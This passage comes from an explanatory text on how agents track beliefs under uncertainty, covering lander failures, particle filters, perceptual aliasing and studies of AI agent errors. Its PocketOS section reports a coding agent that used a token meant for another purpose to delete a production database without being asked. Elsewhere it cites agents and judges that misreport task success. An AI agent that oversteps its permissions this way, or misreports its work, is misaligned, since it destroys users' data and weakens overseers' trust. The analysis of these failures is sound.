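The lander then finished its planned braking. It slowed to less than 1 m/s while upright, and its estimated altitude reached zero when it was still about 5 km up. At 1 m/s, descending the remaining 5 km would have taken 83 minutes. The lander kept sinking slowly until its fuel ran out, and ispace believes it then fell freely to the surface.

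The designers had included the check to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed, but they had not prepared it for the terrain. ispace changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the ground along the route. Running more of these simulations would not have fixed that flaw, and the same was true of Schiaparelli's parachute model.

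A single wild reading often means a sensor fault. A long series of readings that all sit a few kilometres above the prediction and fall at the lander's rate of descent fits an error in the estimate much better, though a biased altimeter could also produce this pattern. A terrain map could have helped here, because the offset appeared where the ground dropped by about 3 km.

After a mismatch, Schiaparelli's software kept using its altimeter, while Hakuto-R's software stopped using its altimeter. Both altimeters were right, and the error was elsewhere in the estimate. A fixed rule about which source to trust after a disagreement will fail whenever the other source is correct. An agent that keeps a belief can instead give some probability to each explanation and update those probabilities with later readings.

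### Probabilities of zero

Keeping a belief doesn't help if the belief gives the truth no probability at all. The correction step can only multiply that probability, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. In the tiger problem, with hearing that is 85% accurate, the number of reports an agent needs to change its mind depends on where it starts:

| Initial probability that the tiger is on the right | Consecutive "right" reports to pass 0.5 | Consecutive "right" reports to reach 0.97 |
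|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 | 10 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

An estimator that initially gives the true state a probability of one in a million needs only four more reports to correct itself than one that starts at one in a thousand. If it starts at zero, no number of reports can correct it. A designer who rounds tiny probabilities down to zero to save computing time can therefore do serious harm.

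A zero in the sensor model has the same effect. If the agent assumes its hearing is perfect, one mistaken "left" report reduces the probability of "right" to zero. If the next report is "right", the agent's model gives that report zero probability, so the update formula divides zero by zero, which is undefined.

If the transition model treats the tiger as fixed, a side with zero probability stays at zero. But if the model allows a 1% chance that the tiger changes sides between reports, the prediction step raises that side's probability to 0.01, and later reports can then change it.

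Particle filters have a similar problem even if no one sets a probability to zero. A particle filter represents the belief by a limited number of guesses, called particles, each a complete possible state. It moves every particle according to the transition model, weights each by how well it explains the observation, and then draws a new set in which heavily weighted particles appear more often. States with no particles near them effectively have probability zero.

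Suppose a particle filter tracks the lander's altitude with 1,000 particles scattered around 2,000 m with a standard deviation of 50 m. The highest will usually be at about 2,160 m. If the true altitude is 5,000 m and the sensor reports it, every particle fits the reading very badly, but the highest fits it slightly better than the others. After the filter scales the weights to add up to 1, that particle has nearly all the weight, and the new set consists almost entirely of copies of it. The filter now gives an altitude of 2,160 m with hardly any spread. On an ordinary computer, though, the unscaled weights would be so small that they would all round to zero, and the program would fail or need a special rule. A common precaution is to scatter a few particles at random across the whole range at each step, which makes the filter somewhat less accurate in normal operation but gives it a chance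 of having a particle near the true altitude.

### When an initial error washes out

If the agent gives the truth some probability and uses every reading, its initial error may fade without any special correction. The world may change so much that the old state stops mattering, or the observations may be informative enough to outweigh the old belief.

Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, analysed the effect of change in the world. Their result depends on a mixing rate, here written m, which measures how far the futures of different states overlap:

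m = min over states i, k of Σⱼ min(T(i, j), T(k, j))

For two starting states i and k, the sum adds up the probability that their predictions for the next step have in common. The mixing rate is the smallest such sum for any pair. To measure the error in a belief, Boyen and Koller use the relative entropy

D = Σₛ b(s) · ln(b(s) / b′(s))

where b is the correct belief given all the evidence and b′ is the agent's belief. They proved that each transition reduces D to at most 1 − m times its previous value. Observations do not increase it on average.

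For example, suppose a valve switches between open and closed with probability 0.1 each minute. An open valve will be open a minute later with probability 0.9 and closed with probability 0.1, and these probabilities are reversed for a closed valve. The two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1, so m is 0.2. After ten minutes, no more than about 11% of the initial error remains on average.

The same argument covers an agent that makes a small error at every step, for instance because it stores a simplified belief. If each step adds at most ε to D, the total error stays below ε/m on average, however long the process runs. For the valve, adding an error of 0.01 each minute would keep the total below 0.05 on average. Boyen and Koller point out that the error can still be large after a very unlikely run of observations, although it then begins to shrink again.

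The guarantee is weak for large systems, and there is none for a state that never changes. The mixing rate of the whole system is at most about 1% with ten independent valves of this kind and 0.01% with twenty, because two opposite settings of all the valves lead to distributions over the next state that barely overlap. Boyen and Koller recover the faster rate when the agent's belief treats the valves as independent. For a tiger that never moves, m is zero, and only the observations can correct a wrong belief.

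Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved a result that relies on the observations and assumes nothing about how the world changes. This suits agents better, because an agent chooses its own actions and a mixing condition would have to hold for all of them. They require the sensor model to be γ-observable, meaning that for any two beliefs b and b′,

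‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁

The right-hand side adds up the differences between the two beliefs, state by state. The left-hand side does the same for the observations each belief predicts. The condition therefore requires different beliefs to lead to noticeably different predictions about the sensor's readings. In the tiger problem, γ is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it is 0.7 when hearing is 85% accurate and zero when hearing is no better than chance.

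Under this condition, an agent that knows the correct models but starts with equal probability on every state will, on average, come within ε of the correct belief after a number of steps proportional to

log(S/ε) / γ⁴

where S is the number of states. The error shrinks exponentially, whereas earlier work without a mixing condition had shown only a slower decline. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the result for a wide range of starting beliefs. An agent with good enough sensors could therefore lose its entire memory and soon be nearly as well informed as before. Individual readings can still make its belief worse, since the guarantee concerns the average.

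The theorem shows how recovery time grows with the difficulty of the problem, but it isn't useful for predicting that time. Golowich and colleagues also give a bound with smaller constants. For two states and a 75% accurate sensor, this second bound requires about 400,000 readings to guarantee an average gap of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 2. Direct calculation shows that five readings are enough if the state is fixed.

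Both results assume correct models and a filter that uses every reading, and these assumptions matter more than the constants. Once Hakuto-R's software had blocked the altimeter, γ for altitude was effectively zero. γ is also zero in Spaan's corridor with three identical doors, because a robot that is sure it is at the first door predicts the same observation as one that is sure it is at the second.

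## Different situations that look the same

In Spaan's corridor with three identical doors, a robot whose camera works perfectly can still be unsure where it is. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, call this perceptual aliasing. They use the term both when one internal picture stands for several states of the world and when one state produces several pictures, depending on where the agent is looking.

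Aliasing does the most harm when states that look the same require different actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only what is in front of it and has to decide whether to back up. The right choice depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but the view ahead is the same either way.

Designers often accept some aliasing to keep an agent's picture of the world manageable. Whitehead and Ballard's simulated robot stacks blocks, and 20 blocks can be arranged in far too many ways for a program to list, so the robot records the features of only two marked places at a time, in 20 bits. If both markers rest on a blue block, two scenes that differ elsewhere can produce the same 20 bits.

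### A corridor with a button and a door

Suppose a robot starts on the middle square of a corridor eleven squares long. It has to press a button at the left end, which unlocks a door at the right end, and then reach the door. It recognises each end when it stands there, but the nine squares in between all look the same to it, both before and after it presses the button.

A robot without memory must choose each move from its current observation alone. If its rule for a blank corridor is "go left", it reaches the button, presses it, steps right, sees a blank corridor and goes back to the button. It repeats this forever. If the rule is "go right", it moves back and forth forever between the locked door and the square next to it.

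| Rule in blank corridor | Average number of moves to finish |
|---|---|
| Always go left | Never finishes |
| Always go right | Never finishes |
| Go left or right with equal probability | 175 |
| Go right with probability 0.6, otherwise left | About 614 |
| Go left until the button is pressed, then right | 15 |

Choosing at random breaks the loop, because the robot eventually reaches the button and then the door. But it undoes most of its own progress along the way. Doubling the distance between the ends quadruples its average time to 700 moves, while the robot with memory needs only 30. Favouring the door makes things worse, because the robot then has trouble reaching the button.

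The successful robot remembers one fact, whether it has pressed the button. Remembering which way it last moved would also work, because it could keep going in that direction until it reached an end. Remembering only its previous observation would not work, because two squares from the button, its current and previous observations are both blank corridor. The robot would need no memory if a lamp lit up the corridor once the door was unlocked.

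### The cost of having no memory

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much an agent can lose by acting without memory. Their example has two actions and two states that look identical to the agent. A different action is correct in each state. The correct action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

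An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step. An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once, then gets stuck in the state where that action is wrong and loses R at every step from then on. If each step's payoff counts for d times as much as the one before, the difference between their totals is at least

2dR / (1 − d)

With R = 1 and d = 0.9, an agent that sees the state collects 10, and one that always repeats the same action collects −8 at best. An agent that tosses a coin at every step averages 0, which is the best an agent can do without memory, according to Singh and colleagues. An agent that alternates its two actions makes at most one mistake, at the start, and collects at least 8. It never works out which state it is in, but it has to remember its last action.

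Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, since R can be any size. This is partly a matter of units, because a larger R also raises the best possible score. Possible totals in this case range from −10 to 10, and the loss is 18 out of that 20. In general, the loss is at least a fraction d of the range, so an agent that gives great weight to future rewards can lose almost all of that range.

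These are worst cases, built to make memory matter. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that agents without memory do fairly well in many partially observable tasks. It also cites a proof that finding the best deterministic rule for such an agent is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every problem as the problems grow. Researchers study these agents anyway because keeping track of the state also takes a lot of computation. Williams and Singh give this reason for their own experiments in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*.

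### When aliasing disrupts learning

Aliasing can harm an agent that learns by trial and error even when the states that look alike require the same action. Whitehead and Ballard demonstrate this with a row of eight states, made up of states 0 to 6 and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent receives 5,000 points when it reaches the goal, and moving right is always correct. States 2 and 5 look the same to the agent.

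The learning method gives each observation a value, which is the payoff the agent expects from there on, discounted for delay. It calculates this from the value of whatever comes next. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the payoff by 0.9, and let V be the single value the agent assigns to states 2 and 5. Moving right from state 4 leads to state 5, so state 4 has the value 0.9V.

In state 3, the agent can therefore go right to a state worth 0.9V or back left to one that appears to be worth V, so going back looks better whatever V is. If the agent passes through states 2 and 5 equally often, V settles at about 3,540 and the value of state 4 at about 3,190. The agent starts to turn back at state 3, although it can recognise that state correctly. Whitehead and Ballard found that an agent using this method abandons the correct policy even if it starts with it, and never settles on another.

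Their remedy was to let the agent look again before it acts. Their robot can move one of its markers to another block without touching anything, and it learns where to look to tell the relevant states apart. The method requires actions to have fully predictable results, and looking again helps only if some available view differs between the states.

### Filling in what was not observed

An agent that cannot tell two states apart may assume one of them by default. A common default is to treat whatever the agent has not seen as absent. For example, booking software that finds no Tuesday flight in its database may report that there isn't one. Programmers call this the closed-world assumption, and it is safe as long as the database is complete.

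For an agent with limited senses, failing to see something is evidence of absence only to the extent that the agent would have seen it. Take the office robot that collects mail, and suppose there is mail in the mail room with probability p. If there is mail, the robot detects it with probability q. After detecting none, the robot should believe that there is mail with probability

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

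Suppose p is 0.5. If the robot has searched the room with a sensor that finds mail 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.09. If it has only glanced through the door and would have noticed mail half the time, the probability is 0.33. If it is still in the corridor, q is zero and the probability stays at 0.5. The default sets the probability to zero in all three cases, which assumes that the robot never misses anything.

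If the robot stores "no mail" for a room it never entered, it creates aliasing in its own memory. It uses the same entry for rooms it searched and found no mail in, so it cannot later tell which entries it has checked. Storing "not yet checked" as a separate value avoids this.

No agent can check everything, so it must rely on some defaults. It should check a default more carefully when the consequences of being wrong are worse. In the tiger problem, a 15% chance of being wrong was enough to make opening a door a bad bet.

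### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He says it was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.

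The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a database storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, which erased the production data and the backups on the same volume within nine seconds. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

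When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If that is accurate, the agent made a convenient assumption about a fact it had not observed.

Little in the command could have corrected the guess. In the version Crane published, it identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits that doesn't show which environment the volume belongs to. A command to delete a disposable test volume would have looked much the same. Railway's system didn't distinguish between the two cases either. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that deletions through the website could be undone for 48 hours, while commands sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to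 those commands. It also recovered the data, which Crane later confirmed, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*.

It is still unclear exactly what the agent got wrong. Its reply describes deleting a staging volume, but Abdelwahab writes that the command deleted a production volume. The agent may have mistaken one volume for another, or it may have deleted the volume it meant to and been wrong about what else depended on it.

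The agent's mistaken belief was only part of the problem. Even if the volume had been a test volume, deleting it would have gone beyond the agent's task, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and the token it used was meant for another purpose. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway, for weak safeguards and overly powerful tokens. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer more limited tokens, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

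### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The agent wrote its reply, which Crane treats as a confession, after the deletion and in answer to a question that implied it had done wrong. A language model produces such a reply from the text in its context, which here would include the commands it had run, its instructions and Crane's question. The agent could write a plausible explanation from this material without any record of what had led it to send the command. Much of the reply repeats rules the agent had been given, and another model with the same log could probably have written something similar.

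An investigator can check part of the reply against the command log. If the agent did not read Railway's documentation, the log will contain no request for it. But the log cannot confirm that the agent "guessed", because that describes its earlier reasoning. The agent may have considered whether production was at risk and assumed that it was not, or it may never have considered the question. It could have written the same reply in either case, so the investigator also faces a kind of aliasing.

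Anything the model wrote before it sent the command would be better evidence, although written reasoning can be incomplete. An investigator could also run the agent many times from the same starting point and change one detail, such as adding a label that marks the volume as production. If the agent then stopped deleting the volume, the missing label probably mattered. If it still deleted the volume, not knowing the environment would be a poor explanation.

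*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a later case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. The headline quotes the model as accepting the blame, but this is no better evidence of its reasoning than the PocketOS reply.

### A text log or an explicit belief

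If language-model agents lose track of what they don't know, a separate program could calculate their uncertainty for them. *Belief-State Engine* proposes a program that runs the exact belief update and shows the language model only the resulting probabilities, not the log of past actions and observations. The paper argues that a language model may respond to differences in the logs' wording, order and length even when the logs support the same belief.

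The paper's abstract describes a comparison with six other methods and a repeat on a second model. The results section compares only three agents, all using GPT-4o: one that sees only the latest observation, one that keeps a written summary of its beliefs, and one that sees the engine's probabilities. Each played 40 games of the tiger problem.

| Agent | Games with the right door | Average times it listened | Average score |
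|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |
| Own written summary | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |
| Engine's probabilities | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.06 |

The agent with the engine did better, but this is little evidence about memory, because the other two agents opened a door on their first turn in every game, based on a single report. At that point a log, a summary and a belief would all have held only that report, so no agent had yet had a chance to forget or misread its history. The engine seems to have made GPT-4o more willing to listen again once it saw a figure such as 0.85.

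The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The paper states that only the engine's 95% confidence interval excludes zero, but the interval it gives runs from −4.41 to 8.24, which includes zero. In a second run of 25 games, the same set-up found the right door in only 21 and averaged −9.23. An agent that waited for a lead of two reports would be right about 97% of the time, so GPT-4o probably opened some doors too early even though it had the correct probabilities. It did respond to them, though, because when the engine ignored every report and left the belief at 0.5, GPT-4o was still listening at the end of 23 games out of 25.

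The second task simulated an attack on a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, giving 64 possible states. The agent with the written summary had the highest average score, 7.87, compared with −2.80 for the agent with the engine and −5.40 for the agent that saw only the latest observation. The confidence intervals were each about 25 points wide and overlapped heavily, so no agent was clearly best. The agent with the engine was somewhat more consistent than the agent with the summary when different histories implied the same belief. But the machines never changed state, so the task did not test whether the engine could track changes.

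None of the three agents worked from a full text log. Two other agents were planned, one that worked from a full log and one that saw recent history alongside the probabilities, but the budget did not cover running them. The central comparison, between a log and an explicit belief, therefore remains untested. A fair test would also have to give every agent the same background knowledge. The engine had the exact transition and sensor models, including the 85% accuracy of listening, whereas the paper describes the instructions shared by all the agents as covering the states, actions and rewards. Part of the engine's advantage could come from having been given the reliability of the reports.

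The paper accepts that a complete log already determines the belief, so its argument depends on language models using their logs badly. The memory-use errors in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* are some evidence that they do, and a program that updates the belief could help with those errors.

The PocketOS deletion looks like a different kind of failure. By the agent's account, it had never checked whether the environments shared the volume, so a belief calculated from its log would not have settled the question either. The engine could have expressed that uncertainty as a number, but only if its designer had included a shared volume among the possible states. The number of states also doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, so 30 such facts give more than a billion states. The agent needed one more observation, which it could have obtained by asking Crane before sending the command.

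## How often humans and AI agents misread what they see

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had never observed the fact it needed. Other failures begin when an agent overlooks or misreads a fact in plain view. To find out how common this is, researchers sort failures by cause and calculate the share that began before any planning. In 2026 studies of AI agents, that share ranges from about a tenth to nearly nine tenths.

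### Situation awareness in aviation

Researchers who study how people work with machines call a person's picture of what is going on situation awareness. Mica Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, divides it into three levels:

- Perception is noticing the relevant facts, such as an altimeter reading of 3,000 feet.
- Comprehension is understanding what the facts mean together, such as that the aircraft is lower than the mountains around it.
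- Projection is working out what will happen next, such as a collision in two minutes.

Endsley treats deciding what to do as a separate step after perception, comprehension, and projection. In POMDP terms, perception takes in the observation, comprehension forms a belief about the state, and projection applies the transition model.

Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, applied these levels to incident reports that pilots and air traffic controllers had sent to a US safety database. They placed about 76% of the errors at the level of perception, 20% at comprehension and 3% at projection. But their perception level covers much more than misreading:

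| Error at the level of perception | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| The person did not monitor or observe available information | 35% |
| The information was not available | 13% |
| The information was hard to detect or tell apart | 11% |
| The person misperceived the information | 9% |
| The person forgot the information | 8% |

Only about one error in eleven was a misreading in the ordinary sense; far more often, the person did not look. A clearer display would help someone who misreads an instrument but do little for someone who is focused on something else.

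Jones and Endsley classified only errors of situation awareness, so their figures don't show how many aviation errors begin before planning. Sorting errors by level also tends to count more of them as perception errors, because a pilot who never looks at the altimeter can't misunderstand it.

### Agents that act on images

Many agents that operate phones, computers and robots use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input. The model receives a screenshot or camera picture and outputs the next action, such as a tap at certain coordinates.

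*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, October 2026) tested 22 of these models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 23 existing datasets. In one question, the model sees a phone screen and has to choose the next action in deleting an account. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 58.5% right, while guessing would get about 25%. To find out why models failed, the researchers collected wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and its written reasoning. They drew up a list of causes, and the same model then chose one cause for each of its errors.

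| Type of task | Most common error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Operating phones, computers and websites | Failing to locate the right element | 78% |
| Games | Misreading the state of the game | 71% |
| Robotics | Misjudging where objects are | 65% |
| Spatial planning | Misjudging depth or distance from a given viewpoint | 62% |
| First-person video | Misinterpreting movement | 39% |

The design of the test favours this result. Two of the four datasets in the first row ask only where to click to carry out an instruction, which leaves almost nothing to plan. Some of the wrong options are points just a few pixels from the right one. The researchers also removed or repaired questions with ambiguous instructions, so a model had little chance to misunderstand the user.

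Perception and reasoning are also hard to separate in these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol got 16% of the questions about phones, computers and websites right when it answered without reasoning first, and 47% when it reasoned at length about the same images. Some errors that look like failures of vision may therefore come from examining the image too hastily.

### Missed changes on the screen

An agent also has to notice what its last action did. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied eight agents on three phone apps and three websites. It grouped screens by purpose, such as all pages for buying an item. On average, the worst fifth of these groups accounted for 60% of the failures.

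The researchers then manually sorted failures from these trouble spots by cause. In 27.3% of them, the agent missed a change on the screen after its action or wrongly assumed it had nothing more to do there. In another 28.7%, it misjudged whether it had completed the task. In 18.2%, it failed to turn an instruction with several conditions into steps, and in 11.2%, it did not know how to use a control, such as a filter.

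Perceptual errors account for 27% of failures if misjudged completion counts as a separate problem, and 56% if it counts as perceptual. An agent that wrongly concludes a booking is complete has a false belief about the state, but the cause isn't necessarily perceptual. The agent may have misread the confirmation page, or it may have read the page correctly and forgotten one of the user's conditions.

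A June 2026 study, Choi, Ko and colleagues' *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, draws the boundaries differently. It sorts the failures of screen-operating agents into four types:

- cognitive failure, where the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether its last action worked
- visual state misunderstanding, where it misreads the visible screen, for instance by believing that a menu is open when it is closed
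- hidden operation blindness, where it misses an operation that is out of sight, such as a command inside a menu
- grounding error, where it chooses the right target but clicks beside it.

A language model labelled the failures of GPT-5.4-mini and could give each one several labels. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, it labelled 73% of failures as involving a misread screen, 83% cognitive failure, 67% hidden operation blindness and 28% grounding errors, before the researchers gave the agent any stored screenshots as memory. Failures averaged 2.5 labels each, so the 73% includes runs in which the agent misread the screen but failed for another reason.

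Long runs push such figures up. If an agent misreads the screen at 3% of its steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one misreading in 40 steps is

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70

even if most of the misreadings do no harm. On AgentNetBench, where the labels applied to single actions, the share with a misread screen was 45%.

### Separating perception from planning

The source of a failure is easier to find if the agent writes down what it understands about the situation before it plans. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, August 2026) describes such an agent for simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. First, a vision-language model explores the rooms and records the facts that matter to the goal, such as which cupboard holds an apple. A language model then plans from those facts. A program containing the simulated world's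 rules blocks impossible actions, such as taking an apple out of a closed fridge, and a search procedure compares possible plans.

The researchers assigned each failure to the earliest stage that prevented success. In the VirtualHome simulator, 2.3% of tasks failed, all because the agent had recorded wrong or incomplete facts. In ALFWorld, 4.5% failed for this reason, and another 1.0% failed after the agent had recorded a usable state. Across both simulators and the three model sizes tested, wrong or incomplete facts accounted for 32 of 36 failures. The agent typically missed small objects that blended into the background, such as a fork on a tabletop.

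The program and the search did much of the planning, so planning rarely failed. When the largest model planned from the same recorded facts without them, it succeeded in only 59% of VirtualHome tasks and 17% of ALFWorld tasks.

The effect on perception's share of failures can be calculated. Suppose the agent gets the state wrong with probability p, and planning fails with probability q when the state is right. If each failure counts towards its earliest cause, perception's share is

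p / (p + (1 − p)q)

For ALFWorld, take p as 0.045. With the program and the search, q is about 0.01 and perception accounts for 82% of failures. When the model plans without them, q is about 0.82 and perception accounts for only 5%, although the agent perceives just as well. A high share can therefore mean that an agent perceives badly or that it plans well. The share is useful for deciding which part to improve next, but it doesn't measure how often the agent misreads things.

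### Unclear requests

Albinhassan and colleagues gave their agents each goal in symbolic form, so there was no wording to misinterpret. Real users are less precise. For the benchmark *ElderBench* (September 2026), Zhan, Zhang and colleagues collected 249 phone tasks from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. One request was simply "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it."

AutoGLM, an agent that operates phones, failed 63 of the 130 tasks it attempted on live apps. The researchers read the record of each failure and assigned it one primary cause.

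| Primary cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the request, or attempting something beyond the agent's abilities | 36 | 57% |
| Planning and keeping track of the state | 21 | 33% |
| Wrong assumptions about apps, accounts or permissions | 4 | 6% |
| Misplaced taps and incorrect commands | 2 | 3% |

If the last two rows count as perceptual, perception accounts for about a tenth of the failures. Even that may be too high, since an agent can wrongly assume that an app is available without misreading anything on the screen.

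The planning row, however, includes cases that belong with the missed screen changes in *GUITAR*. In some, the agent repeated a completed operation or carried on after reaching the goal. In others, it kept to its original plan when the screen no longer matched what it expected. If all 21 of these failures counted as perceptual, the share would rise from 10% to 43%.

Zhan and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. They rewrote 100 of the requests as short, explicit commands and ran the same tasks again from the same starting states. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, and those of another model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, rose from 23 to 46. These increases are too large to be chance, so the original wording caused many of the failures, though AutoGLM still failed 39 tasks with the new wording. The rewriting may have done more than remove ambiguity, because AutoGLM also improved from 5 successes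 to 9 on the 18 requests that were already clear.

### Why the shares differ

| Study | Task | Share of failures involving perception | Who assigned the labels | Labels per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Single questions about images and videos | 78% for phones, computers and websites; 71% for games | The tested model; people checked 100 labels | One |
| Zhang and colleagues | Using apps and websites | 27%, or 56% with misjudged completion | The researchers | One |
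| Choi and colleagues | Desktop computer tasks | 73% | A language model | Several |
| Albinhassan and colleagues | Household tasks with assisted planning | 89% | The researchers | One, for the earliest cause |
| Zhan and colleagues | Older people's requests on a phone | About 10%, or 43% with planning and state tracking | The researchers | One, for the primary cause |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task, because a test can only reveal errors that its tasks give an agent a chance to make. *AgentVQA* leaves little room for misunderstanding the user, while *ElderBench* consists of requests that are easy to misunderstand. Even the same agent fails differently on different tasks. A misplaced click occurred in 28% of GPT-5.4-mini's failures on OSWorld, but in 70% of its failures on WebForge, a set of web tasks with many small buttons and links.

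The studies also put the same mistake into different categories. Suppose an agent taps "Delete", overlooks a box that asks for confirmation, and reports that it has deleted the file. An analyst who looks for the earliest error would call this a perceptual failure because the agent overlooked the box. One who looks for the most visible error would record that the agent stopped too soon. *ElderBench* would probably class the mistake as a failure of planning and state tracking. Choi and colleagues' scheme classes the belief that a failed action succeeded as cognitive, but would also allow a second label for misreading the screen.

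Studies also classify misplaced clicks in different ways. *AgentVQA* treats failure to locate an element as a screen-perception error, while *ElderBench* groups misplaced taps with incorrect commands. Choi and colleagues classify a near miss as an execution error if the agent's reasoning names the right target.

Who assigns the labels also matters. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of whether computer-operating agents had completed their tasks. Three people had independently labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and senior reviewers had settled their disagreements. The models too often accepted an agent's claim of success when it had failed, and relied more on what the agent wrote than on what the screen showed. In the deletion example, such a judge might accept "file deleted" and overlook the box, just as the agent did. This is only indirect evidence about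 the error shares, because detecting a failure is a different task from naming the cause of a known one, and because Gemini had the correct answers when it labelled its own errors for *AgentVQA*.

Human labels can also mislead readers who overlook how many labels each failure may have. The annotators for *OSReward* found reasoning or planning errors in 86% of failed runs, but they could give a run several labels. Those same runs may also contain misread screens, so the share of failed runs with perception errors could exceed 14%.

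Rerunning a task with one detail changed, as an investigator could do for the PocketOS deletion, gives better evidence of a cause than labels do. Zhan and colleagues changed the wording of requests, and Albinhassan and colleagues changed the planner. Zhang and colleagues came close to doing this for perception. They had a second model assess the screen and suggest a next step at the trouble spots they had identified, which raised the average success rate there from 18% to 36%. The improvement could have come from either the assessment or the suggestion. A cleaner test would give the agent an accurate description of the screen and leave the planning to it. If the agent then succeeded, misreading probably caused the original failure. If it still failed, it might also have a second problem that correcting perception would not fix.

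## False information from other sources

An agent can read a screen correctly and still form a false belief because the text is false. Agents get much of their information from others. A pilot, for example, relies on a controller's report of nearby traffic. A language-model agent relies on its user's instructions, web pages, messages from other agents, and software tools, some of which report success when they have failed.

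An agent can often treat a source's honest mistakes like noise, but lies are harder to deal with. A noisy thermometer is no more likely to err when the error matters, and most of its errors are small. A liar can choose the timing, direction and size of an error to do the most harm, and can allow for the checks the agent is likely to run. Atkinson (2015) warned in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* that an attacker who shapes an autonomous system's beliefs could cause faults in its goals and plans. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its reasoning is sound, because even a planner that works perfectly will serve the attacker if it relies on false information the attacker supplied.

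### How far to trust a report

Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.5, and a source that is right 90% of the time asserts that it is true. The agent's belief should rise to

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that someone is making the source assert the claim regardless of the facts. The source then asserts the claim with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 if it is true, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 if it is false. The same report now lifts the belief only to

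0.93 / (0.93 + 0.37) ≈ 0.72

The report is weaker evidence mainly because the source is now nearly four times as likely to assert the claim when the claim is false. Nobody in this example would make the source deny the claim, so a denial must come from the source itself and still lowers the belief to 0.1, as it would without the interference.

More sources help only if the same person cannot control them all. The table gives the correct belief when every source asserts the claim.

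| Chance of interference | One source | Three sources, with separate interference | Three sources, with one person controlling all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

If there is a 30% chance that one person controls all the sources, three reports are barely stronger evidence than one, and an agent that treats them as independent is double counting. Even a 1% chance of common control raises the remaining doubt after three reports from about 1 in 730 to about 1 in 70.

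The chance of interference also depends on the claim. Many more people would gain from making a website give the wrong bank account for a payment than from making it misreport yesterday's rainfall. An agent that gives each source a single reliability score, based on how often the source has been right, will therefore trust a source too much on claims that someone has a reason to falsify.

### Outvoting false sensors

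Suppose a vehicle has five altimeters. Three work properly and read 1,990, 2,000 and 2,010 m, and an attacker makes the other two read 5,000 m. The average is 3,200 m, and the attacker could move it anywhere by choosing a different false value. The median, the middle reading when all five are in order, is 2,010 m. It stays within the range of the three accurate readings whatever the other two altimeters report. An attacker who controlled three of the five could set the median too.

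Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended this idea to systems whose state changes over time. Engineers usually assume that disturbances stay within some limit or follow a known probability distribution, but an attack may do neither. Fawzi and colleagues assume only that the attacker controls at most q of the p sensors, and that the set of attacked sensors doesn't change. Those sensors can report any values, while the unattacked ones are exact.

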